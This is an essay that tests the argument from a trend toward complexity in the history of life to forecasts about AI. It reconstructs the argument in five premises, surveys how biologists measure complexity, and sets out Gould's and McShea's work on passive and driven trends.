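# Does the history of life show a trend toward complexity that can support forecasts about AI?

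## The argument from life's history to AI forecasts

Some historians, futurists and philosophers regard artificial intelligence as the latest stage of a process that began with the first living cells. On their account, life has grown more complex over about four billion years, from single cells to animals, then to minds, then to technology, and each stage has arrived faster than the one before it. Many of these writers conclude from this pattern that people can build machines as capable as themselves, that such machines will come soon, or that the outcome will be good. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether the history of life shows such a trend, mostly without AI in mind.

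The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago. The first cells appeared by 3.5 billion years ago, and perhaps as early as 4 billion. Oxygen began to build up in the air about 2.4 billion years ago. It came from photosynthesis by bacteria that split water with sunlight, which may have evolved several hundred million years earlier. The oldest widely accepted fossils of cells with a nucleus, the kind found in every plant, fungus and animal, are a little over 1.6 billion years old. Animals go back about 600 million years, our own species about 300,000, and farming about 11,000.

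### How its defenders tell it

The story belongs to big history, a small academic field that "seeks to understand the integrated history of the Cosmos, Earth, Life, and Humanity", according to the International Big History Association's definition, which Korotayev and LePoire adopt in *The Singularity in Big History*. Its best-known teacher is the historian David Christian. In *The Ninth Threshold*, an essay for students, he tries to explain how the universe has acquired stars, planets, organisms and people over 13.8 billion years, when the second law of thermodynamics leads physicists to expect order to decay. His answer is that complexity rises at particular moments, when the right ingredients meet the right conditions. He calls these moments thresholds, and his course has eight: the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the solar system, life, the human ability to pool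 knowledge, farming and the modern world. Most of what a biologist would call the history of life, from the first cell to the first talking humans, falls under a single threshold.

Big historians disagree about this scheme. Fred Spier, who taught the subject in Amsterdam, objected in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity* (2022) that the choice of thresholds is arbitrary, and reported the standard reply that they are good teaching devices. In *Complexity in Big History* (2011), he summarized the field as the "rise and demise of complexity", which includes decreases as well as increases, and explained both by flows of energy through matter.

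In *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), the introduction to his book *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny*, also published separately, the American journalist Robert Wright argues that biological evolution and human history both "have a direction, an arrow". He explains this direction through natural selection and game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, without appealing to a mysterious life force. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both can win or both can lose. The three astronauts on the crippled Apollo 13, for example, would either all get home or all die. Wright thinks the genes in one body are in much the same position because they mostly survive or perish with it, so selection favours genes that cooperate in keeping it alive. Among people, he argues, new technology creates new chances for mutual gain, and social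 structures then develop to exploit them. For Wright, growing complexity is the accumulation of these non-zero-sum games.

In *Nonzero*, a summary of his book for the site Metanexus, Wright makes three claims. First, the evolution of a species with roughly our complexity and intelligence was "almost inevitable", given enough time for natural selection to work. Second, once human culture had gathered momentum, the spread of social organisation to the whole planet was almost inevitable too. Third, the direction of both processes is some evidence, though not proof, of a larger purpose. He lists the obvious objections to a direction (the fall of Rome, the species that stay simple for ages, the ones that become simpler) but leaves the replies to the book. To support the claim about purpose, he imagines a very long-lived alien who keeps pruning the tree of life. When she wipes out everything that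 flies, flight evolves again. When she wipes out the cleverest animals, other clever animals eventually evolve. Wright counts this persistence under changing conditions as one of the marks of a process with a goal.

In his latest book, *The God Test*, Wright (2026) calls the arrival of AI "a major threshold" in the history of the planet. Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book, found in it an argument similar to that of *Nonzero*, now applied to AI.

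The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasizes acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, the more capable methods produced at one stage are used to create the next, so the stages get shorter. By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, and the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. By 2001, a major shift took only a few years. He expected the next one to be a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking. He summarizes the argument in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*: "evolution created humans, humans created technology", and humans now use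 that technology to create its successors.

*Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, describes the history of life as smaller units combining into larger ones. Simple cells combined to form the cell with a nucleus, these cells combined into many-celled bodies, and individuals combined into societies. Evolution works only with the material already at hand, so each new level contains the old one. Strong AI, by which they mean AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect, might break this pattern. If it can improve itself, it may no longer need people and could go on evolving without them. If it cannot, or if it chooses to stay, people and machines may form a larger system that contains both, as a body contains its cells.

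AI researchers talk this way too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the shift from self-copying things to designed things is one of the "four great stages of the universe", after stars, planets and life.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the reasoning out step by step, and they differ on details. Put together, though, their versions come to roughly this:

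1. Complexity has risen over the history of life.
2. A persistent cause drove the rise.
3. Our evidence for the rise and for its cause is not an artefact of our being here to look.
4. The same cause also acts on technology.
5. The trend bears on the particular forecast about AI that someone wants to make.

If all five hold, the whole history of life supports the forecast. If any one fails, the forecast loses that support but may still be true for other reasons. Sutton's forecast, for example, rests on other grounds. He thinks the handover of power to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable because no single authority governs humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He brings in the history of the universe only afterwards, when he discusses how people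 should feel about the prospect.

Premise 1 depends on the meanings of *complexity* and *trend*. *Complexity* means the number and variety of a system's parts, or the number of levels at which parts nest inside larger wholes. Panov and colleagues mean nesting, while Wright moves between several senses. A *trend* is a lasting directional change in some statistic of a group, such as its minimum, mean or maximum. Wright's alien sees growth in the number of species, their average complexity, the complexity of the most complex species, and the behavioural flexibility (that is, the intelligence) of the most flexible one. The choice of statistic matters a great deal because any of these could rise while another stayed the same. For example, adding one very elaborate animal to a world of bacteria would greatly raise the maximum complexity but barely change the average.

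It also matters which group a claim about complexity covers. A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as the one from an ancient fish to a particular horse. A *clade* is one ancestor and all its descendants, so that fish's clade also includes frogs, snakes and whales. The human lineage is a single path through the tree of life. Whether complexity rose along that path is a separate question from whether it rose in the clade of all living things.

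Premise 2 is about what causes the pattern. Wright attributes it to the benefits of cooperation, and Kurzweil to feedback from each stage to the next. Both accounts need a cause that makes increases more common than decreases across most of the range of complexity. Complexity could still rise without such a cause, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it had, through undirected change that began near the minimum complexity needed for life.

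The argument's third premise is that Earth's record is evidence of how life generally goes, as well as of how it went here. The premise is easy to miss because nobody writing about evolution needs to state it. Suppose life started on a thousand planets and got past bacteria on only one. Only that planet would have historians, and when they looked back they would find a path from cells to historians, even though life had taken that path once in a thousand times. This bias is called an *observer selection effect*, because only certain histories produce anyone to observe them.

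Premise 4 extends the argument from biology to engineering, and its defenders do this in different ways. Kurzweil treats technology as the same process in a faster medium. Wright's publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes his view as the claim that AI's advance is "driven by evolutionary dynamics like those that led to intelligent life". In the book itself, he focuses on how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, develop. Training adjusts a model by trial and error until it produces coherent text, without any programmer telling it what words mean. Along the way, the model develops internal structures that do some of the jobs that structures in the brain do. Wright calls this "a kind of natural selection", and thinks that a few months of training compress both a long stretch of human evolution and a child's learning. A reader could accept this claim about how engineers make AI without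 accepting the claim in *Nonzero* about why societies grow, and vice versa.

### Three forecasts

Premise 5 changes with the forecast, which may be that advanced AI is feasible, that it will arrive by some date, or that its arrival will be good. These forecasts are often about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on the AI's effects, not on how it works or whether it thinks as people do.

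The claim that AI is feasible depends least on a trend toward complexity. The brain is a physical object that arose without a designer, and this one case shows that matter can be intelligent, whether or not complexity rose on average or anything pushed it to rise. A defender must also give a reason to think that engineers can achieve the same with the time and materials they have. Wright's reason is that neural networks can be trained, and he says it is unclear which functions of the brain they could not in principle replicate. One of his examples is a network of ninety artificial neurons that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Given facts from family trees, it learned to separate words such as "niece" and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother", though nobody had programmed the idea of gender into it.

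Knowing the direction of a trend is not enough to forecast a date. Wright's condition for the evolution of intelligence, "given long enough", could mean ten years or a million. To predict a year from past events, a forecaster needs a quantity measured over time, a curve fitted to the measurements and some reason to expect the curve to continue. Kurzweil tries to supply these by plotting how quickly one milestone follows another. Others accept the acceleration but interpret it differently. Korotayev and LePoire report that a simple function fits a series of events from the birth of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and that it becomes infinite in about 2029. The date at which such a formula gives an infinite rate of change is called its *singularity*. Korotayev and LePoire take this date as the point after which change will begin to slow down. Panov and colleagues, who put the singularity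 no more than a few decades away, also warn that a trend towards it does not mean it will happen.

The third forecast concerns value, which raises a different problem. Complexity is a matter of parts and levels, but whether a change is good depends on what happens to someone, so a defender needs a further premise connecting the two. It would be along the lines of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called the "Panglossian view", the trust that evolution will keep leading somewhere desirable. Christian writes, "I believe Threshold 9 will turn out well for our children", but his ninth threshold is a "conscious planet" that future humans shape by deliberate collective choice, and it has no special connection with AI. He is optimistic because people are good at learning together and have a long record of cooperation, though he says there are no guarantees. Wright is even more guarded. He thinks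 history's direction will probably lead to a stable and more organised world, but he adds that "we could blow up the world."

Another difficulty is deciding whom the outcome would be good for. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to biological humans, and to use only a trivial part of their power serving them. Sutton asks his listeners to step back from the human point of view and take pride in the transition, even though he grants that the outcome could be bad. Patel was not reassured. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change to expect.

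## What complexity means and how it is measured

Testing the argument's first premise, that complexity has risen over the history of life, requires deciding what to measure. Biologists use "complexity" for several quantities, and an organism can have a lot of one and little of another. Szathmáry, Jordán and Pál (2001), in *Can Genes Explain Biological Complexity?*, remarked that people have an intuitive sense of complexity but that the term is "notoriously hard to define". Computer science offers a general definition, the length of the shortest program that would generate an object. This works well enough for a string of digits, but McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, asked how long the shortest program for an actual rain forest would be, and nobody has a way of finding out.

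McShea proposed a narrower definition that people can apply, in which a system is more complex the more types of parts it has, or the more types of interaction among them. An organism and a car are complex, while a raindrop and a rubber ball are simple. He separates the number of types at a single level, such as the kinds of cell in a body, from the number of levels of nesting. This distinction applies to both parts and interactions, which gives four types of complexity. Most measurements are of parts, because biologists usually have to infer the interactions that build a body from its finished shape.

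### Parts and kinds of part

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts, but it mostly tracks size. An elephant has vastly more cells than a mouse but nearly the same kinds of cell. Biologists therefore tend to count types of parts. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) gives the example of a carton of eggs: 12 white eggs make one part type, and 11 white eggs and a brown one make two. In animals, the parts counted are usually cells. A sponge has about 10 cell types, and estimates for humans are above 200.

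Cells are easy to count because they have clear boundaries. To cover less obvious cases, McShea defines a part as a set of elements that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything outside the set. By this definition, a diamond is a part, and so is a conference call between people in different countries, but marbles scattered on a floor are not, because nothing connects them. Applying the definition to a body takes judgement. The rounded head of the thigh bone has its own Latin name, but whether it is a separate part depends on how tightly its material holds together compared with its connection to the shaft. In practice, McShea counts something as a probable part if it is physically separate, differs in composition from its surroundings, or has a distinct shape. A stricter rule gives lower counts, so comparing two organisms means little unless the same rule is used for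 both.

Counting types also ignores how common each type is. The carton with a single brown egg has two types, and so does a carton with six of each colour. Biologists who want to tell these apart borrow a formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to measure information:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of parts that belong to a given type, and the sum runs over all types. With base-2 logarithms, H is in bits. H is low when a part picked at random will almost certainly be of one particular type, and high when it could equally well be any of several.

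Two imaginary animals each have a body of ten segments. In one, all ten segments are identical, so the single type has a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H = 0. In the other, five segments carry legs and five do not. Each type has a share of 0.5, and the base-2 logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so H = −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit. The carton with one brown egg falls between them, at about 0.41 bits. In a real animal, the part of the human backbone above the pelvis has 24 vertebrae: 7 in the neck, 12 that carry ribs and 5 in the lower back. Its H is about 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three types.

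Even here, researchers have to choose between formulas. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) compared the backbones of 1,136 living species using the Brillouin index, a relative of Shannon's formula. For N parts, with n₁ of one type, n₂ of another and so on, the index is (1/N) log (N! / (n₁! n₂! …)). The animal with five segments of each type scores about 0.80 bits. With twice as many segments in the same proportions, it would score about 0.87, while Shannon's H would stay at exactly 1, so the choice of formula determines whether a longer backbone counts as more complex.

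### Irregularity along a series

Shannon's formula does not account for the order of parts, so an animal with five legged segments followed by five legless ones has the same H as an animal in which the two types alternate. The formula also doesn't suit parts that differ by degrees, such as vertebrae. For these, McShea used the range, which is the difference between the longest vertebra and the shortest, and the average distance of each vertebra from the mean, both corrected for body size. A salmon scores low on both measures because its vertebrae are nearly alike, and a horse scores higher.

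Neither the range nor the average distance from the mean depends on the order of the vertebrae. Suppose one animal has four vertebrae with lengths of 8, 8, 12 and 12 millimetres, and another has 8, 12, 8 and 12. Both have a range of 4 and an average distance from the mean of 2. The sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring vertebrae, another measure that Li and colleagues list, is 4 for the first animal and 12 for the second.

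McShea treats irregularity of arrangement as a separate property, which he calls configurational complexity. In his example of a parade, the marchers wear many different costumes, so the parade has many types of part, but they march in regular rows, so its arrangement is simple. He sets the property aside because few biologists had studied it. The palaeontologist James Valentine (2003), however, counts order as one of three features that contribute to complexity in *Architectures of Biological Complexity*, along with the number of parts and their repetition.

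### Levels of nesting

McShea counts levels along the same sequence as Panov and colleagues, from bacteria to cells with nuclei to many-celled bodies, and adds colonies of these bodies, such as corals, as the next level. He compares this nesting to packing eggs into cartons and cartons into boxes. Biologists call the number of levels vertical complexity, or complexity of hierarchy, and the number of part types at one level horizontal complexity, or complexity of parts.

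A living thing can easily rank high in hierarchical level and low in horizontal complexity. In many coral colonies the polyps are all alike, so the colony has very little horizontal complexity at the level of its members. It still sits a level above a tiger, which has far more cell types than any polyp. McShea does not think human sociality is especially impressive on this scale, though living in societies might seem to put people on the same level as the coral. He considers bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies with specialised members, more committed to social life than people are.

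Levels do not always come in whole numbers either. A clump of identical cells is less unified than a dog, and biologists call this degree of unity individuation. McShea suggested measuring it by the number and strength of the connections among a group's members, with tentative results. Anyone counting levels must decide how unified a group has to be to count as a new level.

The answer can also depend on the level at which a researcher counts parts. Animals are more complex than single-celled organisms if the parts are cells, but less complex if the parts are the structures inside cells. McShea counted the types of part inside 26 single-celled organisms and 30 kinds of animal cell, leaving out a standard set that nearly all of them share. The single-celled organisms had 5.54 part types on average and the animal cells had 2.77. Under his strictest rule for what counts as a part, the averages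 were 1.69 and 0.36. These numbers are too low because he worked from published micrographs and descriptions, which omit many structures, but the gap persisted under every rule he tried. A free-living cell has to feed, defend itself and reproduce alone, while a cell in an animal can leave most of that to other cells. A mature human red blood cell, for example, has lost all of its internal structures.

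Measures of complexity can also disagree among vertebrates. Many lineages have lost skull bones as they evolved, so a mammal has fewer than its distant fish ancestors had, yet the standard counts give mammals more cell types than fish. McShea concludes that there is no useful notion of overall complexity. A balloon can have more volume than a cannonball but less mass, so it would be pointless to ask which is bigger overall. He thinks it is equally pointless to ask whether a human is more complex than a trilobite, although the separate measures of complexity could still be correlated, as volume and mass often are.

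### Genome size and gene number

The amount of DNA in a genome is a single number that can be given for every living thing, which seems to avoid these difficulties, but it does not reliably increase with complexity. Geneticists in the 1960s and 1970s expected more "advanced" organisms to need more DNA. Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, give the onion as the standard counterexample. One set of its chromosomes holds about 16 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA, roughly five times as many as a human set. A pufferfish has about an eighth as many as a human, and species within the onion's own genus differ more than fourfold. *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fern from New Caledonia, has 160.45 billion base pairs, about ten times as many as the onion. Its genome was the largest on record when Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024) described it in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome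 shatters size record for eukaryotes*.

Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox, after their term for the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves and spread through the genome, explain most of it. According to *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, the Australian lungfish has about 14 times as much DNA as a human, mainly because repeated sequences fill the stretches between and within its genes. The review *Selfish genetic elements* reports that thale cress, a small weed, and the Norway spruce each have around 30,000 genes, but the spruce genome is about 100 times larger. Palazzo and Gregory estimate that at least 90 per cent of human DNA does nothing for the organism. If they are right, genome size largely reflects how much surplus DNA a lineage has accumulated.

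Textbooks often wrongly say that some amoebae have genomes a hundred times the size of ours. Barzilay, Alcino and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae*, traced the error to an early experimenter who weighed the DNA from cultured amoebae. Amoebae eat other microbes and often have bacteria living inside them, and many also carry extra copies of their own genome, so the sample contained much more than one genome's worth of DNA. The fully sequenced genomes of amoebozoans, the group that includes the textbook *Amoeba proteus*, range from 14.4 to 52.37 million base pairs, less than a fiftieth of the human figure.

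Nobody has yet fully sequenced *Amoeba proteus*. Barzilay and colleagues estimate its genome at 24.5 to 28.1 million base pairs from its number of genes, because gene number and genome size are closely related across 15 sequenced relatives. The exact figure may be wrong, since that relation fails in the spruce and none of the 15 comes from the same branch of the group as *Amoeba proteus*. They also have evidence against the much larger size once claimed that doesn't depend on this relation. The species has 27 pairs of chromosomes, and a genome of that size would make each chromosome nearly twice as long as the whole human genome.

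Humans do not rank highest by gene number either. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, found 21,871 human protein-coding genes across the three main catalogues, which differ on almost one in eight of them. Even if every disputed gene is counted, humans have fewer than thale cress. The total amount of protein sequence that the genes encode is a somewhat better measure of complexity. *The relationship between proteome size, structural disorder and organism complexity* reports that, outside plants, this total rises roughly as the number of cell types to the power 0.25. An organism with twice as many cell types would therefore have only about 19 per cent more protein sequence.

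McShea did not find this paradoxical. Mayonnaise is a uniform substance with a complicated recipe, so there is no reason to expect a product to be as complex as the instructions for making it. It is worth investigating whether organisms with more complex genomes also have more complex bodies, but biologists can't do so if they define a body's complexity as the complexity of its genome.

### Structure and function

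All of these measures describe structure. By McShea's definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one, and a dead animal is as complex as a live one. Many people will find this unsatisfying, because when they call a cat more complex than a clam, they mean that the cat can do more.

*Functional Complexity in Organisms* (McShea, 2000) defines functional complexity as the number of different tasks that natural selection has shaped an organism to perform. A Swiss Army knife has more functional complexity than a screwdriver, and anyone can list the knife's functions because people designed it for them. No such list exists for any organism, because compiling one would require knowing which pressures acted on its ancestors. Clams, for example, may be good at many things that people have never thought to look for. It is also hard to say what counts as one function. Chewing is a single function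 if selection acted on chewing in general, but two if it acted separately on the ability to grind plants and the ability to crush insects.

McShea avoids this problem by counting part types as a proxy for functions. He argues that a function needs some components to act in coordination and others not to interfere. He defines a part by these same two conditions, so selection should tend to place functions in parts. Several functions can share a part when their demands are compatible. A freshwater mussel's shell can serve as armour, ballast and a store of calcium because all three only need the shell to stay there. Functions conflict when they need the same components to move in different ways at the same time, and conflict becomes more likely as a part takes on more functions.

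McShea imagines functions assigned to parts at random, to show how much sharing of parts selection would have to prevent. If an organism has nine functions, and each has an even chance of using any given part, more than 90 per cent of the parts will serve three or more functions. He thinks selection would prevent this, so most parts should have only a few functions, and organisms with more part types should have more functions. The reasoning is plausible, but McShea concedes that little is known about how functions are spread among parts in real organisms. Part counts are therefore a defensible but untested guide to what an organism can do.

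How complexity is measured matters for the larger argument because its defenders want the trend to lead to minds. Intelligence is a capacity, whereas counts of part types and levels of nesting describe an organism's structure. To find out whether complexity and intelligence go together, biologists have to measure complexity without reference to intelligence and then compare the two.

### The ranking with humans at the top

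Most people who believe in the trend have in mind a sequence from single cells through simple invertebrates, fish and mammals to people, and have not measured anything. *Complexity and evolution* (McShea, 1991), a survey of the literature, found that evolutionists had agreed for at least a century that the complexity of bodies increases, though they had almost no empirical evidence for it. McShea suggested that cultural biases might help sustain the consensus.

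In 1996 McShea suggested that the Great Chain of Being, an ancient ranking of all natural things by their perfection, probably still influenced ideas about complexity. Biologists had officially abandoned the scheme, and many had become wary of the word "progress", so he wondered whether "complexity" had become a code word for closeness to humans. One of his examples is a list of stages that the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins published in 1969. It runs from self-copying molecules through bacteria, cells with nuclei, many-celled organisms, organisms with tissues and organs, animals with limbs and nervous systems, and warm-blooded animals to humans. The early stages are steps in nesting, since the molecules sit inside the cells. But animals with tissues do not sit inside animals with nervous systems, so the standard changes partway through the list without explanation. McShea made a similar complaint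 about the "major transitions" of John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, which end with human language. Several of these transitions involve nesting or division of labour, but he could find no feature common to all of them.

Christian's thresholds are open to the same objection, because no single count of parts or levels applies from the first stars through life to farming. Panov and colleagues are more consistent because they use nesting throughout, but by that measure corals and bryozoans made the step from individuals to societies long before people existed.

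The usual reply is that the human brain must be exceptionally complex. McShea agrees that it would be surprising if it were not, in some sense and at some scale, but he would expect the same of any enlarged and specialised organ, such as the branching, feathery tentacles of sabellid worms. He claims only that nobody has a basis for comparing what the tentacles add to a worm with what the brain adds to a person. By 2015 he was blunter, and called the popular story, in which complexity means sophistication, "nonsense" from a scientific point of view. People are bigger than bacteria, are nested more deeply, have more genes and use more energy for their mass, but these differences do not provide a scale of sophistication on which both could be scored.

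### What a measure needs before anyone can test a trend

McShea proposes defining complexity before looking at the results. Some researchers instead start with systems they already regard as impressive, such as brains, and look for what these have in common. He considers that legitimate as exploration, but a scale built around human features will place humans near the top, and a history plotted on it will rise towards them. A fair test must allow for the possibility that humans turn out to be nothing special. The choice of cases must be fair too, because in most of the studies McShea reviewed, a trend was foreseeable before anyone took a measurement.

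The measure must also apply across groups. The number of cell types comes closest, since every animal has cells. But specialists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than worms or jellyfish, and closer study reveals finer distinctions, so some of the apparent gap between humans and other animals may reflect uneven study. Backbones and limbs are easier to compare fairly, but only within the groups that have them. Researchers who use them must assume that a change in one structure reflects a change in the whole body, and McShea noted that nobody had tested this assumption.

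Measuring a trend over hundreds of millions of years requires data from the past, and cells seldom fossilise well enough to count. Valentine and his colleagues instead counted cell types in living members of each group and assigned the result to the time when the group first appeared. This amounts to assuming that the first sponges had about as many cell types as sponges have now, and it misses the peak in any group that once had more and then lost some. Bones and shells give direct evidence. Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, left shells marked with wavy seams, and researchers can measure how intricately each seam folds, although the animal's soft body has almost always rotted away.

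## Passive and driven trends

Even if biologists agreed on a measure and found that average complexity had risen over the history of life, they would still need to establish the argument's second premise, that a persistent cause drove the rise. An average can rise even when no lineage tends to become more complex. To see how, we can treat complexity as a single number, whether it measures cell types, levels of nesting or something else, and follow the whole spread of values as well as the average.

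### Gould's left wall

In *Trends as changes in variance*, his 1988 presidential address to the Paleontological Society, Gould argued that biologists misread many trends because they treat an average or extreme value as a thing that moves, when often the variation among species has changed. In *Full House* (1996), he applied this idea to life as a whole.

Gould argues that the first organisms had to be about as simple as an organism can be, because something as complex as a lion could not have formed directly from the non-living chemicals of the early ocean. He calls this lower limit the "left wall" because the simplest forms are on the left of a graph of complexity. Bacteria are close to this limit. As species multiplied, those that became simpler ended up at levels of complexity that already existed, while those that became more complex could reach new levels. The maximum complexity of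 living organisms therefore tended to rise over time, and the mean may have risen too. The most common level of complexity (the mode) remained that of bacteria.

Gould prefers the mode because a few extreme cases can shift the mean a long way, as when one billionaire raises a town's mean income without making anyone else richer. He also notes that the record-holders for complexity are not a line of descent. His list runs from a bacterium through a cell with a nucleus, a marine alga, a jellyfish, a trilobite and several others to a sabre-toothed cat and a human, and after the first two steps none of them is the ancestor of the next. Gould writes in *The Pattern of Life's History* that five-sixths of the story concerns only single-celled creatures. This counts against a strong, steady push towards complexity, though he allows in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* that a shortage of oxygen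 might explain the delay.

Gould borrows an old illustration from probability teachers to show that a wall alone can produce a trend. A drunk man leaves a bar and staggers at random, five feet at a time, either towards the bar's wall or towards a gutter thirty feet from it. If he hits the wall, he stays there until a stagger takes him away from it. He always ends up in the gutter, after 42 staggers on average, although he is equally likely to stagger in either direction.

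Gould adds that the man would reach the gutter even if he favoured the wall, which is true, but it would take far longer. If three staggers in four go towards the wall, he needs 2,172 staggers on average to get there, and each extra five feet of pavement would take about three times as long to cross as the five feet before it. So the right tail can lengthen against a bias, but only very slowly.

Gould raises this case because he suspects that any overall bias runs towards simplicity. Hundreds of thousands of species are parasites, and many that live deep inside their hosts have lost organs they no longer need. The adult *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, is little more than a bag of reproductive tissue with roots. But Gould also gives a reason to doubt his suspicion, which is that *Sacculina* may be more elaborate than its free-living ancestors when its whole life is counted. Its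 larvae go through several free-swimming forms, then one that cements itself to a crab and injects the cells that grow into the adult.

Gould's most detailed case concerns body size, not complexity. Planktonic foraminifera are single-celled sea creatures with skeletons that fossilise well. They have spread into many species three times, twice after mass extinctions. Each time the founders were small, and the largest and average sizes then rose. Palaeontologists had treated this as good evidence that selection favours bigger bodies. Gould plotted the sizes of 377 species at their first appearance and found that small species persisted throughout and that the most common size showed no lasting increase. Later, three palaeontologists at Florida State University compared ancestors with descendants among 342 species and found that descendants were smaller as often as they were larger.

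The wall in this example comes from a sieve. Researchers wash sediment through a mesh, usually with 150-micrometre holes, and lose the smaller foraminifera. A wall in the data may therefore not exist in nature, and anyone who explains a trend by a wall has to show that it does.

### McShea's definitions and a small model

In 1994 McShea named the two possibilities driven and passive trends, the terms biologists now use. *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, reports that he classified trends by the forces that act on their lineages. A trend is driven if the forces mostly push in the same direction, and passive if they push in different directions in different places. Gould's wall produces a special case of a passive trend, in which lineages near the wall can only become more complex and lineages elsewhere can become more or less complex.

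In a passive trend, each species may still become simpler or more complex for a reason, but the changes have no overall direction, just as each molecule in a spreading gas moves because others hit it while the gas as a whole drifts in no particular direction. Natural selection can produce either kind of trend. Selection that steadily favours more complex organisms produces a driven trend, while selection that only kills organisms below a certain complexity sets a lower limit and so produces a passive one. A bias toward complexity could also come from the way bodies develop, without selection. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have since proposed such a bias, which they call the zero-force evolutionary law.

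A small model illustrates the difference. Every lineage starts at the wall, a complexity of 1, and moves up or down one unit at each step, except that a downward step from 1 leaves it at 1. In the fair model, a step is equally likely to go up or down, and in the biased model it has a three-in-four chance of going up. After one fair step, half the lineages are at 1 and half at 2. After two, half are at 1, a quarter at 2 and a quarter at 3. After four steps, the shares are as follows.

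| Complexity | Fair model (sixteenths) | Biased model (out of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28 |
| 2 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 |
| Mean | 2.19 | 3.40 |

The mean has risen from 1 in both models, and both have lineages at 5, so a rising mean and a rising maximum do not distinguish a passive trend from a driven one. The share of lineages at 1 is a better guide. It is 37.5 per cent in the fair model, where 1 is still the most common value, and only 11 per cent in the biased model. After 100 steps, the fair model has a mean of 8.5 and still has 8 per cent of its lineages at 1, while the biased model has a mean of about 51.5 and fewer than one lineage in a million at 1.

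The fair model also produces a lower peak than the one Gould describes for bacteria. After 100 steps, 1 is the most common value, but 2 and 3 each have nearly as many lineages. The model needs something more, such as lineages that rarely change, to produce a peak as tall as Gould's. Gould seems to have had this in mind, because he describes additions to the right tail as rare.

### Three tests and how they mislead

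McShea proposed three ways to tell passive trends from driven ones in real data. The easiest is to look at the minimum level of complexity. In a passive trend, nothing favours complexity itself, so some species should stay as simple as the first ones were. In a driven trend, a bias towards complexity acts on all lineages, so the simplest should disappear or at least grow scarce. Bacteria are as abundant as ever, which Gould took as strong evidence that the trend for life as a whole is passive.

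Yaeger (2009) argues in *How evolution guides complexity* that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. In McShea's simulations, the minimum rose under a driven trend, but lineages could change without branching, which has the same effect as a lineage splitting in two and the parent immediately dying out. When McShea allowed change only through branching, the minimum hardly rose.

If every lineage in the small model splits in two at each step and each daughter moves independently, there are 256 lineages after eight steps. On average, 70 of them are at 1 in the fair model and about eight in the biased model. An observer who looks only at the simplest lineage will usually find it at 1 in both models, despite the strong bias in one.

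Yaeger also objected that the simulations gave every lineage the same chance of extinction, whereas bacteria have such large populations that they are very hard to wipe out. Larger organisms don't generally replace bacteria either, since bacteria can live in animals' bodies. On this view, the survival of bacteria is poor evidence about whether a bias towards complexity operates among animals. Gould recognized part of this problem. He accepted that a few simple species might survive a driven trend and proposed checking whether they became rarer.

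The minimum can also mislead in the other direction. *Evolutionary Trends* gives the example of a group in which the simpler branches happen to die out while the new branches happen to be more complex. The minimum then rises just as it would if every lineage were becoming more complex, even if none is.

A stronger test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many became more complex and how many became simpler. The result depends on the ancestor chosen. In the fair model, if the ancestor starts at 1, ten in sixteen descendants are more complex after four steps and none are simpler, which looks like a strong bias. If it starts at 10, well away from the wall, five in sixteen are more complex, five are simpler and six are the same. With the biased steps, 74 per cent of the descendants of an ancestor at 10 would be more complex and 5 per cent simpler.

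Palaeontologists can seldom identify an actual ancestor, so they often use substitutes, such as the earlier and later species of one genus, or an early species that they assume resembles the common ancestor. Some researchers have inferred ancestors from living species alone. That method is least accurate when there has been a trend, because the living species have all evolved away from the ancestral state.

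The remaining test uses skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution with a long tail on one side, and doesn't require data on ancestors. Life as a whole has a long right tail under either kind of trend. But McShea reasoned that a smaller branch that began far from the wall should have a symmetrical spread if the trend is passive, because its species gain and lose complexity equally often, and a right tail if the trend is driven.

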